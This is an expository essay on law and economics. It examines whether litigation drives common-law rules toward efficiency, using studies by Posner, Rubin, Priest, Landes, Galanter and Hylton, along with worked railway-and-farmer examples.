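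Richard Posner, whose claim Rubin and Priest had tried to explain, later studied with Niblett and Shleifer whether one rule, the economic loss rule, had settled (*The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, 2010). The rule prevents people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue him in tort for the cost of reinstalling them, though she may be able to sue for breach of contract. If the rain ruins her furniture, she can sue in tort. Supporters argue that the rule is efficient because builders and owners can agree beforehand on who will bear purely financial losses, and they know their business better than a judge does.

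The study covers all 461 decisions the researchers could find by American state appellate courts in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. Because people disagree about which version of the rule is efficient, the researchers tested one with no exceptions and one with the exceptions that most states recognise, such as fraud. If the law were converging on the first version, all exceptions should become rarer, whereas convergence on the second should eliminate only the idiosyncratic exceptions, which a few states accept and others reject.

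Neither happened. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in about 63% of cases, a generally recognised exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%. Exceptions became less common over the first two decades, then more common in the last decade, including the idiosyncratic ones. Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged on the rule with its generally recognised exceptions.

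The states also went in different directions. New York courts allowed exceptions in 16% of cases and California courts in 53%, but exceptions were becoming more common in New York and less common in California. Colorado courts let homeowners sue builders in tort for financial losses, while courts in neighbouring Utah do not. Niblett and colleagues could not explain the variation between states by economic growth, how states choose their judges or the judges' political views.

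Persistent disagreement among the states fits the two-rule model, in which some inefficient rules always survive. The reversal in the 1990s is harder to explain, because if relitigation rates and judges' views stay the same, the share of efficient rules moves steadily towards its long-run level and does not turn back. Something must therefore have changed. Plaintiffs began to allege fraud more often and negligence less often. This shift explains some of the rise in generally recognised exceptions but not the rise in idiosyncratic ones, which happened because courts adopted exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected.

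But the study cannot show whether selection was at work, because it did not compare how often people litigated under the efficient and inefficient versions of the rule. A count of court decisions can also miss the effect of selection, which improves the rules that people live under between trials. In the example with 800 rules, three-quarters of the rules are efficient in the steady state, but half the trials concern inefficient rules and half the decisions favour them. In this model, the long-run share of decisions that favour the efficient rule always equals the share of judges who favour it, whatever the relitigation rates.

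Niblett and colleagues argued that selection should not distort their results, because they read each court's statement of the law instead of inferring the law from how often plaintiffs won. That answers the worry about misleading win rates well, but it leaves open whether the law in litigated cases resembles the law everywhere else. They also considered recording each state's position in every year, which would have come closer to measuring the rules in force. They decided against it, partly because a single stray decision could lead them to misclassify a state that generally followed the rule.

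One of their findings does suggest that repeated litigation might help. States with more of these cases used idiosyncratic exceptions less often, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to include such exceptions than its later ones. Rubin and Priest would predict roughly this pattern if the exceptions are inefficient. However, judges might instead have learned from experience with the rule, and Niblett and colleagues' interpretation is closer to this.

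Someone who thinks the common law is efficient could also argue that the exceptions were efficient on the particular facts of each case. Niblett and colleagues concede that their data cannot rule this out. They doubt it, partly because at least one judge dissented in 19% of the cases that applied an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that applied a generally recognised one.

### The wider record

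More broadly, Sokol found that most fields of law show no general movement towards efficiency. This objection carries some weight because he looked at fields where economic reasoning should matter most.

One reply to Sokol is that some of his fields are poor tests of the model. Bankruptcy and patent law rest largely on federal statutes, which judges can interpret but usually cannot replace, so relitigation is less able to change the rules there than in torts. A weaker reply is that these fields have already reached their steady states, after which the model predicts no further improvement. Anyone who makes it concedes most of Sokol's argument, because a field can reach its steady state with many inefficient rules still in force.

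Sokol attributes the efficiency of antitrust, the law against monopolies and other restraints on competition, to a single goal, a single top court and very few substantive changes by the legislature in a hundred years. If the judges share that goal and it is close to efficiency, almost all of them will favour the efficient rule. The steady-state formula then gives mostly efficient law even when litigants challenge good and bad rules equally often. The success of antitrust therefore seems to support Posner's explanation, that judges aim at efficiency, more than Rubin and Priest's. A single top court might also help selection, because one successful Supreme Court challenge can change the rule for the whole country, whereas opponents of an exception to the economic loss rule have to win state by state.

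## When a failed challenge strengthens the rule

In the two-rule model, a failed challenge costs the challenger his legal fees and changes nothing else. The selection argument relies on something close to this as its third premise. If each defeat makes the next challenge harder, challenging an inefficient rule more often could help preserve it.

Landes and Posner raised this objection against both Rubin and Priest. If litigants care about precedent, as they do in Rubin's model, they will avoid challenging bad rules for fear of losing. If they don't care, as in Priest's model, they will challenge bad rules, but judges will mostly confirm them.

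### What a loss does to the next case

As Landes and Posner read Rubin, a win changes the next plaintiff's chances but a loss does not. They imagine an injured person who has only a 10% chance of winning because nearly all the precedents favour the other side. If he wins, the old precedents count for little, and the next plaintiff's chance rises above 50%. If he loses, the next plaintiff's chance is still 10%. Challengers can therefore keep trying until one succeeds, at no cost except their lawyers' fees.

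Landes and Posner thought a single decision was unlikely to cancel a hundred earlier opinions on the other side. They modeled precedent as a stock of accumulated decisions for and against a rule, in which recent decisions and those of higher courts count for more. The balance of this stock determines p, the chance that the next court will reach the efficient outcome. An efficient decision raises p slightly, and an inefficient one lowers it by about as much.

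Many lost cases set no precedent. Landes and Posner note that jury verdicts and most trial judgments go unpublished, so most precedents come from appeals. If a jury decides that lightning burned the farmer's hay, the next farmer is hardly worse off. But if the first farmer appeals, argues that kiln owners should be liable for their sparks, and loses on that point, the precedent makes the next farmer's case harder to win.

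### Which disputes are worth a trial

In a larger version of the railway example, the farmers' future costs will be $500,000 if the railway is never liable for fires. If it is always liable, its own future costs will be $200,000 and the farmers will have none, so liability is efficient. Each appellate decision moves the chance of liability by ten percentage points, and future costs change in proportion. A win for the farmers therefore saves them $50,000 and costs the railway $20,000, a joint saving of $30,000. A loss costs the farmers $50,000 and saves the railway $20,000. A trial costs each side $5,000, and both sides agree about p.

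The farmers' expected gain from a trial is p × $50,000 − (1 − p) × $50,000 − $5,000, which simplifies to (2p − 1) × $50,000 − $5,000. The railway's expected loss is (2p − 1) × $20,000 + $5,000. They go to trial when the farmers' gain is greater than the railway's loss. If D is the joint saving from one small step towards the efficient rule, and c is each side's legal costs, this happens when

(2p − 1)D > 2c

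As before, the value of the crop that has already burned drops out.

| Chance of an efficient outcome | Farmers expect to gain | Railway expects to lose | Joint gain from a trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $25,000 | $17,000 | $8,000 | Trial |
| 60% | $5,000 | $9,000 | −$4,000 | Settlement |
| 30% | −$25,000 | −$3,000 | −$22,000 | No trial |

In the last row, seven trials out of ten would add another precedent against the farmers. Unless the burned crop was very valuable, they will drop the claim. The railway would gain from a trial, but there can't be one unless the farmers sue.

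With these figures, p must exceed two-thirds before a trial is worthwhile. In Rubin's model, the same farmers would go to trial with a 30% chance of winning. A win would save them $500,000 and a loss would cost them only their legal fees. They would therefore expect to gain $145,000, while the railway would expect to lose $65,000.

Landes and Posner's more general formula covers both models. If k is the effect of a loss on future costs as a fraction of the effect of a win, the condition for a trial is

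[p − k(1 − p)]D > 2c

Rubin sets k at zero and makes D the whole difference between the two rules, while Landes and Posner set k at one and make D small. The true values could lie anywhere between these, and whether people challenge bad rules depends heavily on them.

The result does not depend on the railway being the defendant. If the farmers could prevent the fires more cheaply than the railway, the disputes that went to trial would be those in which precedent already favoured the railway. The result also holds when the parties do not know which side they will be on next time, as in Landes and Posner's example of two shipping companies, each as likely to rescue the other's ship as to need rescuing.

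### Dormant rules

Rubin later described the rules that people litigate in this model as "efficient but not completely efficient". If the farmers start with an 80% chance of winning and win, their chance rises to 90% and the joint gain from another trial rises from $8,000 to $14,000. If they lose, their chance falls to 70% and another trial is still just worthwhile. If losses bring it down to 60%, the trials stop. Starting from 80%, liability eventually becomes certain about 92% of the time and otherwise stays at 60%. Landes and Posner expected the process to stop a little short of certainty, because each further decision would save less, until the saving no longer covered the cost of a trial.

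A rule that starts at 30% stays there, but the railway and the farmers still plan around it. The railway has little reason to fit spark arresters, the farmers leave land unplanted, and their combined future costs are $410,000 instead of the $200,000 they would be if liability were certain. Landes and Posner describe similar waste where a government can take private land, possibly without paying. Owners who doubt they would be compensated invest less in their land or choose investments that pay off quickly, even on land the government never takes.

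It is therefore hard to tell whether a rule that nobody litigates is a good one. Priest's argument implies that uncontested rules tend to be efficient, according to *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* (Fon, Parisi and Depoorter, 2005). In Landes and Posner's model, many uncontested rules are bad ones that nobody dares to challenge. Landes and Posner also mention a third possibility in *Legal Precedent* (1976), a "superprecedent" so clear that people avoid disputes under it or settle them at once, though they thought such precedents were rare.

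Landes and Posner still agreed with Rubin that litigation pushes the law towards efficiency when both sides have strong and equal future stakes. (Unequal stakes, unequal spending on lawyers and the chance to contract around a rule all change the result.) Efficient rules become firmer and inefficient ones stay as they are, so the average improves. This is a much weaker result than Rubin's, in whose model inefficient rules eventually disappear. In Landes and Posner's model they can last indefinitely, and a field of law that starts with mostly inefficient rules will keep most of them.

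### How dormant rules return to court

Landes and Posner did not expect bad rules to stay dormant in practice. They thought this result probably came from their assumption that the two sides always agree about p. In their view, disagreement about the likely outcome is probably the main cause of litigation. If the farmers put their chance of winning at 60% and the railway puts it at 30%, the farmers expect to gain $5,000 from a trial and the railway expects to gain $3,000, so both would rather go to trial than settle.

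This kind of disagreement becomes more likely as precedents get older. In a 1976 paper, Landes and Posner treated precedents as capital that loses value over time. A decision about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons is less useful once people drive cars. As precedents become less useful, lawyers find it harder to predict what a court will do, more disputes go to trial, and the new decisions replenish the stock of precedents. A rule therefore becomes more likely to return to court the longer it goes unlitigated.

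How long this takes depends on how quickly precedents lose their force. Landes and Posner used the ages of cases cited by federal courts to estimate a loss of 4–5% a year, which would halve a precedent's value in about 14 to 17 years. *The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent*, a later study, found a faster decline. Between a precedent's first and twentieth years, the rate at which it was cited fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the courts of appeals. A steady decline of that size would halve the rate every seven or eight years. The two studies' measures are not quite comparable, and a judge may follow an old rule without citing the case that established it.

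The rate probably also differs between fields. In Landes and Posner's sample of federal appeals from 1974–75, the tort and contract precedents that judges cited from courts other than the Supreme Court averaged about 16 years old. Comparable civil rights precedents averaged about four years old, partly because the field was growing so fast. A bad tort rule might therefore stay out of court longer than a bad civil rights rule.

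If precedents aged faster, the objection to Rubin would be weaker. Dormant rules would return to court sooner, and gradual change would be less plausible, because Landes and Posner used their low estimate of the ageing rate as evidence that one new decision rarely outweighs the old ones.

But relitigating a rule does not mean it will be overturned. If precedents on both sides have aged equally, the balance still favours the railway. Farmers who put their chance at 60% when it is really 30% will lose seven times out of ten, and each loss adds a recent precedent to the old ones supporting the rule. These new precedents may remove the uncertainty that brought the rule back to court and leave the rule in place.

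### How more litigation could entrench bad rules

The litigants in Priest's model have no stake in future cases, so the danger of setting a bad precedent does not keep them out of court. Landes and Posner accepted, for the sake of argument, that inefficient rules bring more cases to trial. But they argued that most cases under an inefficient rule end in inefficient decisions, and that each decision makes the next court more likely to decide the same way, so more litigation would entrench the rule.

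In the earlier example with 100 efficient and 100 inefficient rules, whether litigation improves the law depends on what a failed challenge does. Litigants take 40 of the inefficient rules and 20 of the efficient ones to trial, and this time judges follow the existing rule in three cases out of four. They uphold 30 of the inefficient rules and reject 10, and they uphold 15 of the efficient rules and reject five. In Priest's model, each rejection replaces a rule and each affirmation does nothing, so the number of efficient rules rises from 100 to 105. In Landes and Posner's model, every decision adds a precedent, and the law gets worse because the same 60 decisions produce 35 inefficient precedents and only 25 efficient ones.

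Landes and Posner illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly precedent favours efficiency. Areas of law start evenly spread along it, with an average of 0.5. After a period of litigation, the average for the inefficient half falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while the average for the efficient half, which has fewer trials, rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. The overall average is then about 0.46. These figures are hypothetical.

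Landes and Posner objected that the judges in Priest's model produce the same proportion of efficient decisions whatever earlier courts have decided, so precedent plays no part. They argued that even judges who follow their own preferences will tend to decide as earlier judges did, as long as the preferences of judges as a group change slowly.

This reply creates a problem for their argument. Entrenchment requires judges to rule for the railway because earlier judges did. If a judge instead rules for the railway because she thinks as her predecessors did, the earlier decisions show how she is likely to rule but don't cause her ruling. One more decision for the railway would then not change the next farmer's chances.

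It also requires them to give the majority of past decisions more than its proportional weight. Suppose 90 precedents favor the railway and 10 favor the farmers, and the farmers' chance of winning equals their share, 10%. Another railway win lowers that chance to 9.9%, while a win for the farmers raises it to 10.9%. The railway wins nine times as often, but each of its wins moves the chance only a ninth as far, so on average further litigation leaves it at 10%. Further litigation does make the chance harder to move later, because each new decision is a smaller share of the total. If precedents worked like this, even litigants with strong and equal future stakes would have no joint reason to go to trial, whether the rule was good or bad.

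Judges may well give extra weight to the side with more precedents. Landes and Posner suggest that appellate courts want the law to be consistent, so when precedents conflict, they overrule, limit or ignore those on one side. Conflicting precedents also cause more disagreement about who will win, and so more trials. Litigation would then push an uncertain rule towards being settled, probably in favour of the side that already had slightly more support. Landes and Posner said that Priest's comments on a draft had helped them see this, and admitted that it went beyond their model.

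If they are right, a few early decisions could have a lasting effect. Depoorter and Rubin cite similar work by the legal scholar Mark Roe, who used chaos theory to describe how starting conditions and accidents can change the course of the law. An efficient rule could lose out because the first two or three plaintiffs were unsympathetic, even if most judges had no strong view either way.

### How plaintiffs shape the record

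In some legal systems, judges openly give weight to a consistent line of decisions. Louisiana follows the doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which no single decision binds a judge but a settled line of decisions has considerable authority. German courts have a similar idea. Fon and colleagues model such a system, in which a new type of claim becomes easier to win once more than half of past decisions have accepted it, and harder to win if fewer than half have.

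Plaintiffs decide which claims the courts will see. In the model, a plaintiff sues only if he expects to gain from it:

pW − (1 − p)L − c > 0

Here p is the plaintiff's chance of winning, W is what he receives if he wins, L is what he loses if he fails, and c is his own legal costs. L might be a penalty that the court imposes or the harm to his position in later disputes. He therefore sues when

p > (L + c) / (W + L)

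If W is large compared with L, people will bring claims they will probably lose. Suppose 15 orchard owners believe smoke from brick kilns has spoiled their fruit, and no court has decided whether kiln owners are liable. Each would receive $9,000 if they won and lose $1,000 if they failed. Five have clear evidence and an 80% chance of winning, while the other ten have weak evidence and a 20% chance.

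| Legal costs per plaintiff | Chance needed to make suing worthwhile | Claims filed | Expected wins | Share of decisions for plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 15% | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| $1,500 | 25% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

When suing is cheap, all 15 owners sue and most of them lose, so later courts become less willing to accept claims about smoke. When suing costs $1,000 more, only the five owners with strong claims sue, and later courts become more willing to accept claims about smoke, even though the judges and the evidence are the same.

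Suing makes sense for each of the ten owners with weak claims, but it makes things worse for future plaintiffs. Conversely, a person with a strong claim may not sue because it is worth too little to cover the legal costs, even though winning would have helped others. Fon and colleagues conclude that there can be too much or too little litigation for plaintiffs as a group. They draw no conclusion about whether society is worse off, because the claims that succeed most often need not be the ones the law should recognise.

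They also leave out settlements, which could change the record a great deal. If the kiln owners settled the five strong claims, the courts would decide only the ten weak ones, and plaintiffs would win two of those.

Plaintiffs can also choose where to sue. Fon and colleagues describe an earlier model by Fon and Parisi in which some judges are more willing than others to expand people's rights to sue. Plaintiffs with borderline claims go to the more willing judges, who therefore get more chances to set precedents. Over time the law allows more kinds of claim, even if the average judge doesn't want it to. As in the smoke example, the direction of change depends on which cases reach which court and may have nothing to do with efficiency.

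Some plaintiffs may even sue expecting to lose. Depoorter and Rubin describe Depoorter's argument that the defeat of a sympathetic plaintiff can attract press attention and pressure the legislature to change the law. A failed challenge would then strengthen the rule in court while making a statute against it more likely. This could be a good way to get rid of a bad rule, but it relies on politicians to make the change that Rubin and Priest expected from judges.

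### Where replacement and accumulation fit

The replacement model, in which a win changes the rule and a loss changes nothing, fits best when one court has authority over all the others and the question has a clear answer. Landes and Posner note that a single decision has limited authority unless a higher court lays down the rule for lower courts in the same jurisdiction. If a state's highest court decides that kiln owners are liable for sparks, every trial judge in the state must apply the new rule, even if many older opinions say the opposite. If the court upholds the old rule, trial judges keep applying it. The loss may discourage the next challenger, but it probably doesn't make his position much worse if the rule was already well settled.

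The accumulation model fits better when courts of equal rank decide similar questions and none can bind the others. It also suits rules that depend heavily on the facts. A decision that one kiln owner took reasonable care has little bearing on other kilns, so it takes a series of decisions to show what precautions the law requires. A farmer who loses such a case on appeal gives every kiln owner with similar equipment a precedent to cite.

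Both models can apply to the same rule. In the construction disputes that Niblett and colleagues studied, a state's highest court could accept or abolish an exception to the economic loss rule for its own state in one decision. That decision was only one more precedent for courts in other states to consider.

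## Unequal stakes and unequal spending

So far, the farmers along the railway have gone to court as a single litigant, with $100,000 at stake and enough money for a trial. The argument's fourth premise is that the people who would gain from a better rule can bring the case and pay for it, but often they can't. A farmer may have one fire in his life, while the railway runs trains past every farm on the line.

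In Rubin's model, precedents then come to favour the railway, the only side with future stakes. The law improves if the railway happens to be the side that should win, and otherwise it gets worse.

### One railway against many farmers

Suppose the farmers do not organise and none of them expects a second fire. As before, a trial costs each side $5,000 and a challenge to either rule has an even chance of succeeding. Making the railway liable would cost it $40,000 in future and save future farmers $100,000. A fire has just burned a crop worth $5,000.

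If the efficient rule is in force, the railway owes the farmer $5,000. By fighting the claim, it gets an even chance of saving that $5,000 and the $40,000 in future costs, so it expects to gain $17,500 after legal costs. The farmer expects to lose $7,500, which is half his $5,000 plus his legal costs, so he cannot offer the railway enough to drop its challenge. If the inefficient rule is in force, a farmer who sues has an even chance of winning $5,000 but must spend $5,000 on the case. He expects to lose $2,500, so he doesn't sue. When the farmers acted together, they challenged the inefficient rule, and the railway did not challenge the efficient one.

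The farmer can still keep the railway from getting its precedent by dropping his claim. Once the railway refuses to pay, he will do so, even though he gets no money, because he expects to lose $2,500 by going to trial under the efficient rule too. To get its precedent, the railway needs a farmer who has lost more than $10,000 and would therefore gain from a trial.

The table gives what each side expects from a trial, compared with what happens if the farmer drops his claim.

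| Rule in force | Crop burned | Farmer expects | Railway expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway is liable (efficient) | $5,000 | −$2,500 | +$12,500 | Farmer drops the claim |
| Railway is liable (efficient) | $12,000 | +$1,000 | +$9,000 | Trial |
| Farmers bear the loss (inefficient) | $5,000 | −$2,500 | −$27,500 | No suit |
| Farmers bear the loss (inefficient) | $12,000 | +$1,000 | −$31,000 | Settlement |

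A farmer who has lost $12,000 is willing to sue under either rule. Under the efficient rule, which makes the railway liable, the railway also wants a trial. It will eventually win one, and the rule will be overturned. Under the inefficient rule, which leaves the loss with the farmers, the railway would pay him up to $31,000 to avoid risking the precedent. He will accept anything over $1,000, so they settle and the rule stays in place.

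Landes and Posner thought this danger was smaller, because in their model each decision shifts the odds only slightly. In the larger railway example, one win for the farmers saved them $50,000 and cost the railway $20,000. If the farmer who sues bears only a tenth of the farmers' future costs, a win saves him $5,000 on top of his damages, and the two sides together gain from a trial only if his chance of winning is below one in six. But a farmer with so little chance will rarely sue. At 10%, his burned crop would have to be worth more than $90,000 for a suit to be worthwhile. They concluded that a defendant with larger stakes could strengthen an inefficient rule, but that this tendency was probably weak because the victims would not press their claims.

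Rubin's historical example is English nuisance law, which covers smoke, noise and similar harms between neighbours. In the early nineteenth century, most of these disputes were between landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get court orders to stop the nuisance. By the end of the century, the polluters were mostly industrial firms and the victims were individuals or landowners. Precedents came to favour the firms, and statutes against pollution had little effect. This fits the theory, but it is hard to say whether the law became less efficient. Joel Brenner, the historian whose account Rubin used, thought people might have accepted the pollution in return for the benefits of industry. Judges who agreed could have reached the same decisions without pressure from litigants.

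The common law's reputation for opposing monopolies seems at first to be a counterexample. Each customer has less to gain from ending a monopoly than the monopolist has from keeping it, so one-sided stakes should have produced law that favours monopolies. Rubin thought the reputation was undeserved. He cited Robert Ekelund and Robert Tollison, who argued that English courts had favoured competition because Parliament and the Crown were fighting over the right to grant monopolies.

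### What extra money buys

These examples fix legal costs at $5,000 a side, but people with more at stake usually spend more. *Dispute and Its Resolution* (Barzel, 2000) explains how much they should be willing to pay. Each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth up to $1,000 if a court might award $100,000, and up to $10,000 if it might award $1 million.

Goodman (1978), in *An economic theory of the evolution of common law*, argued that litigants' spending improves the law. In Rubin's summary, an efficient precedent is worth more to the people it helps than an inefficient one is worth to their opponents, so the people who benefit from the efficient precedent spend more and are more likely to win. Efficient precedents can then prevail even if people take both kinds of rule to trial equally often.

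To see how this could work, suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If F is what the farmers gain by winning and R is what the railway gains, and each side spends the amount that is best for it given what the other spends, then

farmers' chance of winning = F / (F + R)

and each side spends the fraction FR / (F + R)² of its own stake. The table applies this to a fire that burned a $5,000 crop.

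| Who sues | Farmers' side has at stake | Railway has at stake | Farmers' side spends | Railway spends | Chance of the efficient result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the farmers together | $105,000 | $45,000 | $22,050 | $9,450 | 70% |
| One farmer alone | $5,000 | $45,000 | $450 | $4,050 | 10% |

Goodman's argument works when the farmers sue together. When one farmer sues alone, liability is just as efficient, but most of the people it would help are not paying for lawyers, and the railway outspends him nine to one. Even when the farmers sue together, the two sides spend $31,500 on a single trial, more than half of the $60,000 that liability would save.

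Landes and Posner used accidents at railway crossings to analyse unequal stakes. They assumed the railway could prevent accidents at lower cost than the victims and had more at stake in future cases. If precedent favours the victims only slightly, the railway can spend enough to make itself the likely winner. It will then welcome trials, and precedents in its favour will accumulate. If precedent strongly favours the victims, no sensible amount of spending will be enough, so the railway settles and the efficient rule survives. The railway still pays less than it otherwise would, because the victim knows it could outspend him at trial. The outcome therefore depends on how efficient the law was to begin with and how much spending can change a court's decision.

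Shipowners whose vessels collide have roughly equal stakes, so Landes and Posner predicted that the law of ship collisions would be closer to efficiency than the law of crossing accidents. They left testing this prediction to others.

They also considered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American agency that brings cases against businesses over false advertising and unfair competition. The FTC has more interest in precedent than most of the firms it pursues. Landes and Posner suggested that its best strategy might be to pick small firms with little at stake and outspend them. Most of those firms would settle, but any trials would tend to produce precedents in the FTC's favour. A farmer who sues the railway only once can deny it a precedent by dropping his claim, but a small firm can't drop a case the FTC has brought against it. One-sided stakes are therefore probably more dangerous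 when the repeat player decides whether to sue.

### Do repeat players win more often?

Marc Galanter's 1974 essay "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" is the best-known account of why repeat players might win. Galanter called one-time litigants "one-shotters". They tend to have few resources, as Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* notes. According to Grossman, Kritzer and Macaulay's *Do the 'Haves' Still Come out Ahead* (1999), Galanter explained trial results mainly by the structure of the legal system.

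Repeat litigants have advantages besides money. Grossman and colleagues describe a manufacturer that expects lawsuits over a particular part. The manufacturer can pay for research and plan its defence before anyone sues, then adjust the plan from one case to the next. It can also build informal relationships with judges, hearing examiners and court clerks. Similarly, a railway could pay once for a study of how far sparks travel and use it against every farmer on the line. Each dollar spent would then help the railway more than it would help a farmer, so a lone farmer's chance of winning would be lower than the 10% in the table.

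Rubin credited Galanter with showing that parties with lasting interests tend to win, and added the point about efficiency, which Galanter had not discussed. But Galanter described his essay as "speculations" in its subtitle, and most of the evidence comes from other studies. In the trial-court research that *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) summarises, governments generally won more often than businesses and other organisations, which won more often than individuals. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead Over Time* compared the success of repeat players and one-time litigants in the US Courts of Appeals from 1925 to 1988. These courts are just below the Supreme Court, and their rulings are final in most federal cases. The paper also found that earlier research on a wide variety of appellate courts supported Galanter.

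Win rates alone cannot show why repeat players win. Suppose sparks cause 100 fires, and the railway was careless in 50 of them and careful in the other 50. Judges treat everyone alike, finding the railway liable in 80% of the careless cases and 20% of the careful ones. If every case went to trial, the railway would win half. Suppose instead that it settles 40 of the careless cases and 10 of the careful ones. It then wins 34 of the remaining 50 trials, or 68%, although it has no advantage in court. A fair test would compare cases of equal strength, which a ranking of governments, businesses and individuals doesn't do.

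Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, thought that a quarter of a century after Galanter's essay it was still unclear whether the "haves" came out ahead in litigation, and that nobody had yet shown that being a repeat player mattered. He may have been too sceptical about the first point, given how many studies agree on the ranking. The second is harder to answer, because repeat players are usually also richer, and perhaps more careful about which cases they fight.

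What repeat players win also matters for Rubin's theory, because a railway could win 70% of its cases on the facts for decades without changing the rule.

### The side that knows more

To settle weak cases and fight strong ones, a litigant must know which is which. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) argues that this knowledge can change the law even when both sides have the same stakes and judges favour neither side.

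Suppose a farmer sues a railway for $40,000, with the same judges as in the 100 fires and trial costs of $5,000 a side. The railway knows whether it was careless, but the farmer doesn't, so he puts his chance of winning at 50% and wants at least $15,000 to settle. If the railway was careless, it expects to lose 80% of the time and will pay up to $37,000, so the two settle. If it was careful, it expects to lose only 20% of the time and will pay no more than $13,000, so they go to trial. Every trial therefore involves a careful railway, and farmers win only one in five. In Hylton's full model both sides also make random errors, so some careless defendants end up in court, but careful ones still go to trial more often. When the plaintiff knows more than the defendant, plaintiffs with good claims go to trial and those with bad ones settle.

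As evidence, Hylton points to lawsuits over defective products. In figures from the legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg, plaintiffs won 25% of tort cases and 57% of contract cases, such as those over a warranty. In a tort case, the manufacturer usually knows more than the customer about whether its design was reasonable, whereas both can read the terms of a warranty. Hylton argues that unequal stakes can't explain the difference in win rates, because the defendants are manufacturers in both kinds of case. But manufacturers may have more at stake in tort cases. A ruling that a design is unsafe could bring claims from everyone who bought the product, while a ruling on the wording of one warranty might matter much less.

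If Hylton is right, informed defendants who obeyed the law have an outsized influence on it. His main example is medical malpractice, where courts decide whether a doctor was negligent mostly by asking whether she followed the custom of her profession. He suggests that this rule may have grown out of many cases that careful doctors fought and won, each establishing that a particular practice was acceptable. He thinks the rule is probably efficient, but he does not claim that the process always produces efficient rules.

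Hylton's model also offers another explanation for the railway-friendly negligence law that Horwitz blamed on judges. Farmers who could not tell whether a railway had been careless would sue, and careful railways would fight and win. Observers would see railways win case after case and suspect the judges of favouring them.

Knowing more about the judge is less benign than knowing more about the facts. If one side knows that a judge is prejudiced in its favour, it will take more cases to her and win more often than its opponents expected. Her prejudices will then become part of the law. Hylton expects this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents who keep losing will lower their expectations and settle more. But he notes that one-time litigants may never get enough experience to adjust. His example is a seller from another state facing local plaintiffs' lawyers, who are repeat players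 because they specialise in product claims.

### Lawyers as repeat players

Plaintiffs' lawyers bring similar claims for decades, even though an injured client may sue only once in her life. In 1994, Rubin and the economist Martin Bailey argued that these lawyers had used litigation to shape modern American tort law. As Zywicki explains their argument, tort lawyers benefit from rules that increase liability, litigation and damages, and their trade group, the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, helped them organise.

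Suppose a lawyer receives a third of whatever his clients win. If courts make the railway liable, he expects to handle 30 more claims of $5,000 each, which would earn him $50,000. A single farmer with a $5,000 crop would not find it worthwhile to spend $5,000 in legal costs for an even chance of winning. The lawyer can pay those costs himself and still expect to come out more than $20,000 ahead, because he has a stake in future cases that no farmer has.

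This only partly answers the objection about one-sided stakes, because the lawyer and his clients want the same rule only up to a point. Liability is efficient in this example because it leads the railway to fit spark arresters, but each fire the arresters prevent leaves the lawyer with one fewer claim to bring. He would earn more from a rule that made the railway pay for fires it could not prevent, since those would keep happening. That rule would be inefficient if farmers could prevent such fires cheaply by moving their crops.

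It is unclear how much of modern tort law this explains. Rubin later wrote that he and Bailey had shown that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for its shape. But manufacturers and insurers, on the other side, also have a lot at stake in future cases, and Zywicki notes that scholars disagree about whether tort law has become less efficient.

### Pooling scattered stakes

Lawyers can bring future stakes into a case whose parties have none, and Landes and Posner list several other ways this can happen. A trade association or a civil rights group such as the NAACP can support a member's lawsuit. In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people with the same complaint. Someone who is not a party can file a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument about how the decision would affect others.

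Suppose 20 farms each bear $5,000 of the $100,000 in future costs. If each contributes $250 to a joint lawsuit with an even chance of success, each expects to gain $2,250. But a farmer who contributes nothing expects to gain $2,500, as long as the others still sue, so he is tempted to let them pay. Together the farmers expect to gain $45,000 after legal costs, so they will sue only if organising themselves costs less than that.

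Rubin thought differences in these organising costs explained much of what economists had attributed to the difference between common law and statutes. In the nineteenth century, organising was expensive, so most litigants were individuals and most law was efficient, whether judges or legislatures made it. Cities, telephones and television later made it cheaper for groups to form, and these groups used both courts and legislatures to get the rules they wanted. At least four of the six "unconscionability" cases he took from Epstein had friend-of-the-court briefs. Rubin considered those decisions inefficient, so they are examples of pooled stakes moving the law toward inefficient rules.

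Some groups can also organise much more easily than others. Rubin points out that workers can form a coalition among themselves more easily than with the consumers who buy what they make. He reports Jack Hirshleifer's general conclusion that the law may favour whichever side can most easily gather resources for litigation. The result would be efficient if everyone affected organised and knew their own interests, but organising and learning those interests always take resources.

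Class actions have the same weakness. Posner favoured them because they let people combine claims too small to pursue separately, such as those of customers who have each lost a few dollars to fraud. Rubin agreed about small frauds and pollution, but expected class actions to also help the groups that already lobbied for inefficient statutes. Low-paid workers backed by unions might, for instance, persuade judges that wages below some minimum were unconscionable. Opponents would organise too, and he gives the example of the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, founded to oppose labour unions in disputes over compulsory membership. Each side then spends much of its money cancelling out the other's efforts.

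Insurance may be the best way to pool stakes, because it does so without anyone setting out to change the law. A driver expects few accidents, but her insurer handles thousands of claims. The insurer is as likely to cover the injured driver in the next case as the one who caused the injury, so it has little reason to prefer rules that favour either. Rubin therefore expected the law of car accidents to be fairly efficient. He cited Elisabeth Landes's finding that accidents increased where states adopted "no-fault" insurance. As he admitted, this suggests only that one alternative was worse, not that the old rules were efficient. Pooling by insurers works less well for the farmers and the railway, because a company that insures only farms would want the railway to pay whether or not that was efficient.

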